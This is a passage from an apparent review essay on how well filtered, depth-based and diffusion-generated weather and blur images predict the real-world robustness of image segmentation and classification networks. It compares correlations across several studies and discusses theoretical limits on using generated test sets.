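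Some classes had weak correlations that are not visible in the average. In fog, the correlation was 0.83 for trucks and 0.73 for cars, but 0.21 for fences and 0.03 for walls. Scores on the generated images would therefore be almost useless for choosing a network to detect roadside walls in fog.

Visual similarity was a poor guide to which test would best predict performance on real images. By FID, the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images were closer to real foggy photographs than the depth-based fog was (163.3 against 182.8), yet scores on them predicted scores on real photographs slightly less well. Loiseau and colleagues warn that FID also reflects the different street layouts in Cityscapes and ACDC. SSIM failed to predict how well object detectors performed in *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. This is another reason not to treat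 the severity levels that Kar and colleagues matched by SSIM as equally difficult.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about simple filters. They tested about 26 segmentation networks on ACDC and on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C filters at severity 3. The average score over the filters correlated at 0.759 with the score on ACDC, which they consider strong enough to make filters a reliable stand-in. They don't report how well scores on clean Cityscapes images predict ACDC scores, so part of the correlation may come from differences in the networks' general quality.

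Their results for individual conditions vary widely.

| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The snow filter did about as well as generated snow in the other study, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that its pictures look different from real snow to a person. This is good evidence for the defenders of simple filters, at least for snow. The brightness result is weaker evidence because the filter brightens pictures, while night darkens them.

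The fog filter's correlation was half the 0.70 that Loiseau and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks, and with about 26 networks the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.65. The frost filter, which lays a picture of ice over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did, so a filter's name is weak evidence of which real condition it represents.

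These results apply only partly to ImageNet. Street scenes contain objects at many distances, and a segmentation network has to label them all. Many ImageNet photographs show one object close to the camera, and depth-based fog changes nearby objects little. The small advantage depth-based fog had over clean photographs in street scenes could therefore disappear for a classifier.

### Depth-based blur and After Effects

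No comparison of this quality exists for blur. Labelled photographs with real blur are scarce and expensive, so Kar and colleagues used their 200 After Effects images as a substitute. One network's errors on these images had a correlation of 0.80 with its errors on the depth-based versions, which was higher than the correlation for shot noise, the control.

The control suggests that depth-based blur captures an effect specific to focus, not just which rooms are hard under any corruption. But the scenes are rendered and the blur comes from software, so the experiment compares two synthetic effects.

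The extra training on depth-based corruptions cut a network's error on the After Effects images from 6.50 to 4.94. But its average angular error rose from 23.67 to 24.65 degrees on OASIS, a collection of real photographs in which people marked some surface directions.

That rise doesn't show that the training failed, because OASIS contains ordinary photographs without added blur and so tests whether the training harmed the network in normal conditions. Before any training on corruptions, the network's error was 24.42 degrees, almost the same as at the end. Kar and colleagues also warn that OASIS results can vary a lot because each picture has few marked points. They conclude, fairly, that the network became more robust without getting worse on clean photographs. They show sharper-looking predictions on their own camera pictures and on YouTube videos but give no error figures for these, so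 they don't measure whether the 24% improvement on After Effects images carries over to real blur.

### Generated weather and real weather photographs

For classifiers, the most direct comparison is between generated weather images and OOD-CV's real photographs sorted by weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs, then generated images of the same ten classes in snow, rain and fog. The network's accuracy stayed at about 95% up to 1.5 on the strength scale and began to fall at 2, with fog causing the largest drop. Even at the strongest scales, the network was more accurate on the generated images than on the real weather photographs.

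Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to the real photographs. OOD-CV's builders selected photographs with one unusual feature, but the photographs can also differ in size, sharpness and noise, which may account for part of the lost accuracy. On this view, the generated images isolate the effect of weather better.

The generated images may also be too easy. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a ResNet-50 scored 85.2% on ordinary photographs of the ten classes and about 69% in real bad weather. If that network is comparable with the one in the newer study, the generated images at scales where the weather had hardly any effect were about 10 points easier than ordinary photographs. The main CNS-Bench images show a similar gap, with ResNet-50 recognising 91% of the unshifted ones and about 80% of ImageNet's photographs.

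Both explanations can be true, and existing results don't show how much each contributes. For predicting performance, however, the first is partly a weakness of the generated images. A snowstorm tends to make photographs dim, noisy and poorly focused. Leaving these effects out makes it easier to study snow on its own, but a camera in a snowstorm will record all of them. Someone relying on the scores from generated images would expect higher accuracy outdoors than the network achieved on OOD-CV.

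Dünkel and colleagues also searched the generated images for the closest matches to two OOD-CV photographs, and the matches look convincing. Because the search picks the best few images from a large set, it shows that the set contains realistic images but not how common they are. The accuracy comparison used only one network, so it can't show whether classifiers rank in the same order under generated weather as under real weather.

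### Training gains as indirect evidence

Dünkel and colleagues cite a 10-point gain on ImageNet-R, from fine-tuning a ResNet-50 partly on CNS-Bench images, as evidence that generated images have something in common with real ones. They reason that training on generated snow, for example, would help a network in real snow only if the two were alike in some way.

The gain is large and the test images are real, but ImageNet-R consists of drawings, toys and other renditions, so the result is evidence about the style shifts and not the weather shifts. Dünkel and colleagues also report no comparison with a network fine-tuned on unshifted generated images, which would show how much of the gain came from the styles.

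ImageNet-D reports an experiment that shows more clearly how training and testing can give different results. A ResNet-18 was fine-tuned with either more ImageNet photographs or generated pictures that the surrogate models had classified correctly. The gains below are in percentage points over the original network.

| Extra training images | Gain on ImageNet-D | Gain on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1.80 | 3.27 |
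| Easy generated images | 19.26 | 4.61 |

Training on the generated images gave a score 1.34 points higher on ObjectNet's real photographs than training on the extra ImageNet photographs. This is a real benefit, though repeating the training from a different random start could change such a small lead. On ImageNet-D, the generated images appeared more than ten times as useful as the photographs. Most of that advantage didn't carry over to ObjectNet, probably because the training images and ImageNet-D's test images came from the same generator and shared its style.

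Training images can be useful even if they are easier or harder than real conditions. Training on a picture of a bench in a pool may make a network rely less on grass and pavement, even if the water looks fake. A network learns little from pictures that are too easy, and researchers can later test it on real photographs to see whether the training worked. In a test set, pictures that are too easy raise the scores directly, and researchers can't detect the error from the scores alone.

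Loiseau and colleagues have the best direct evidence for this difference. In a second experiment, they used a diffusion model to add objects that don't belong on a road, such as penguins and bathtubs, to Cityscapes scenes. They compared all 23,040 pictures with 656 that people had picked as realistic. When the pictures were used to test how well networks notice unknown objects, results on the selected pictures had correlations of around 0.8 with results on real photographs, and correlations for the full set were generally weaker. The two sets worked equally well as training data. With the detector set to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels, training on either set cut the false alarm rate from 11.8% to about 8%. The full set was 35 times as large as the selection, which may have made up for its lower quality.

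Research on fog gives similar indirect evidence. Fog-removal networks worked better on real foggy roads after training on *SynFog* than after training on Foggy Cityscapes, which left artefacts and distorted colours in their output. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that a mix of fog densities let detectors match fixed-density training with 25% less synthetic data. A mix can help training even if no single density is accurate, but a graded test is only as good as the match between its levels and real fog.

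### Errors on real and generated images in 90 networks

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, asked how far error on generated images can diverge from error on real ones. They had a vision-language model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. Four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, made 32,200 new pictures from these descriptions, so each had roughly the same content as a real photograph.

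The encouraging result comes from 90 networks of 14 types, trained only on generated images. For each generator, networks with lower error on generated test images also tended to have lower error on real photographs. The highest $r^2$, for the best generator, was 0.92 (a correlation of 0.96), which would make its images a very good basis for ranking these networks. However, the networks ranged from very simple designs to modern ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. They were also trained on generated images, while robustness benchmarks test networks trained mostly on photographs. The experiment included no snow, fog or other nuisance shift.

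In a second test, a network learned to tell real photographs from generated ones almost perfectly, even though many of the generated pictures look real to people. Generated images must therefore differ from real ones in some consistent way. An ordinary classifier could behave differently on the two kinds of picture as a result, though the test doesn't establish that it uses this difference to recognise an object such as a bear.

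To show how differently a network can behave on generated and real images, Odunlami and colleagues trained one on correctly labelled generated images and real photographs whose labels they had reversed. Its error was as low as 0.5% on generated images but 99.25% on real ones. They stress that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a network. But its existence proves that a generated test set, however large, can't guarantee good performance on photographs.

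If real images lie outside the region that the generated ones cover, a flexible enough network can be right on every image in that region and still be wrong on every real image. This remains possible however similar the two sets are, as long as they don't overlap. The same reasoning applies to filtered and rendered images, since a network that could tell them from photographs could also treat them differently.

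A guarantee returns only if neither the network's output nor the true label can change abruptly between similar images. Around each correctly classified generated image there is then a neighbourhood in which the network's answer must stay right. If $U$ is the union of these neighbourhoods, then

$$\text{real error} - \text{lowest possible error} \le P(\text{a real image lies outside } U)$$

Odunlami and colleagues checked this bound only on simple two-dimensional data, and they consider it an open question why ordinary networks behave so much better than the worst case. They still recommend validating thoroughly on real data, especially where safety is at stake.

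Correlations between benchmark scores and performance on real images hold within a single generator, but results from different generators don't show the same relationship. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a separate ResNet-50 on images from each of 13 generators and tested it on new images from the same generator and on real photographs.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on real photographs |
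|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| FLUX-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The four networks that scored above 97% on generated images scored between 9.9% and 22.1% on real ones, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 73.0%. Across all 13 networks, the correlation between the two scores is −0.45. With so few networks this could be chance, but it provides no evidence that higher scores on generated images predict higher scores on photographs. The likely reason is that newer generators produce more uniform images of each class, which makes them easier to classify.

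This complicates the result from Loiseau and colleagues, in which the larger Stable Diffusion XL gave the best predictions in fog. Their generator had to follow the layout of a real street, which limited how far it could simplify the scene, but generators working from a class name have no such limit. If someone rebuilt CNS-Bench with a 2026 model in place of Stable Diffusion 2.0, the snow might look better while the buses underneath became easier to recognise. The new scores would need to be checked separately against real photographs.
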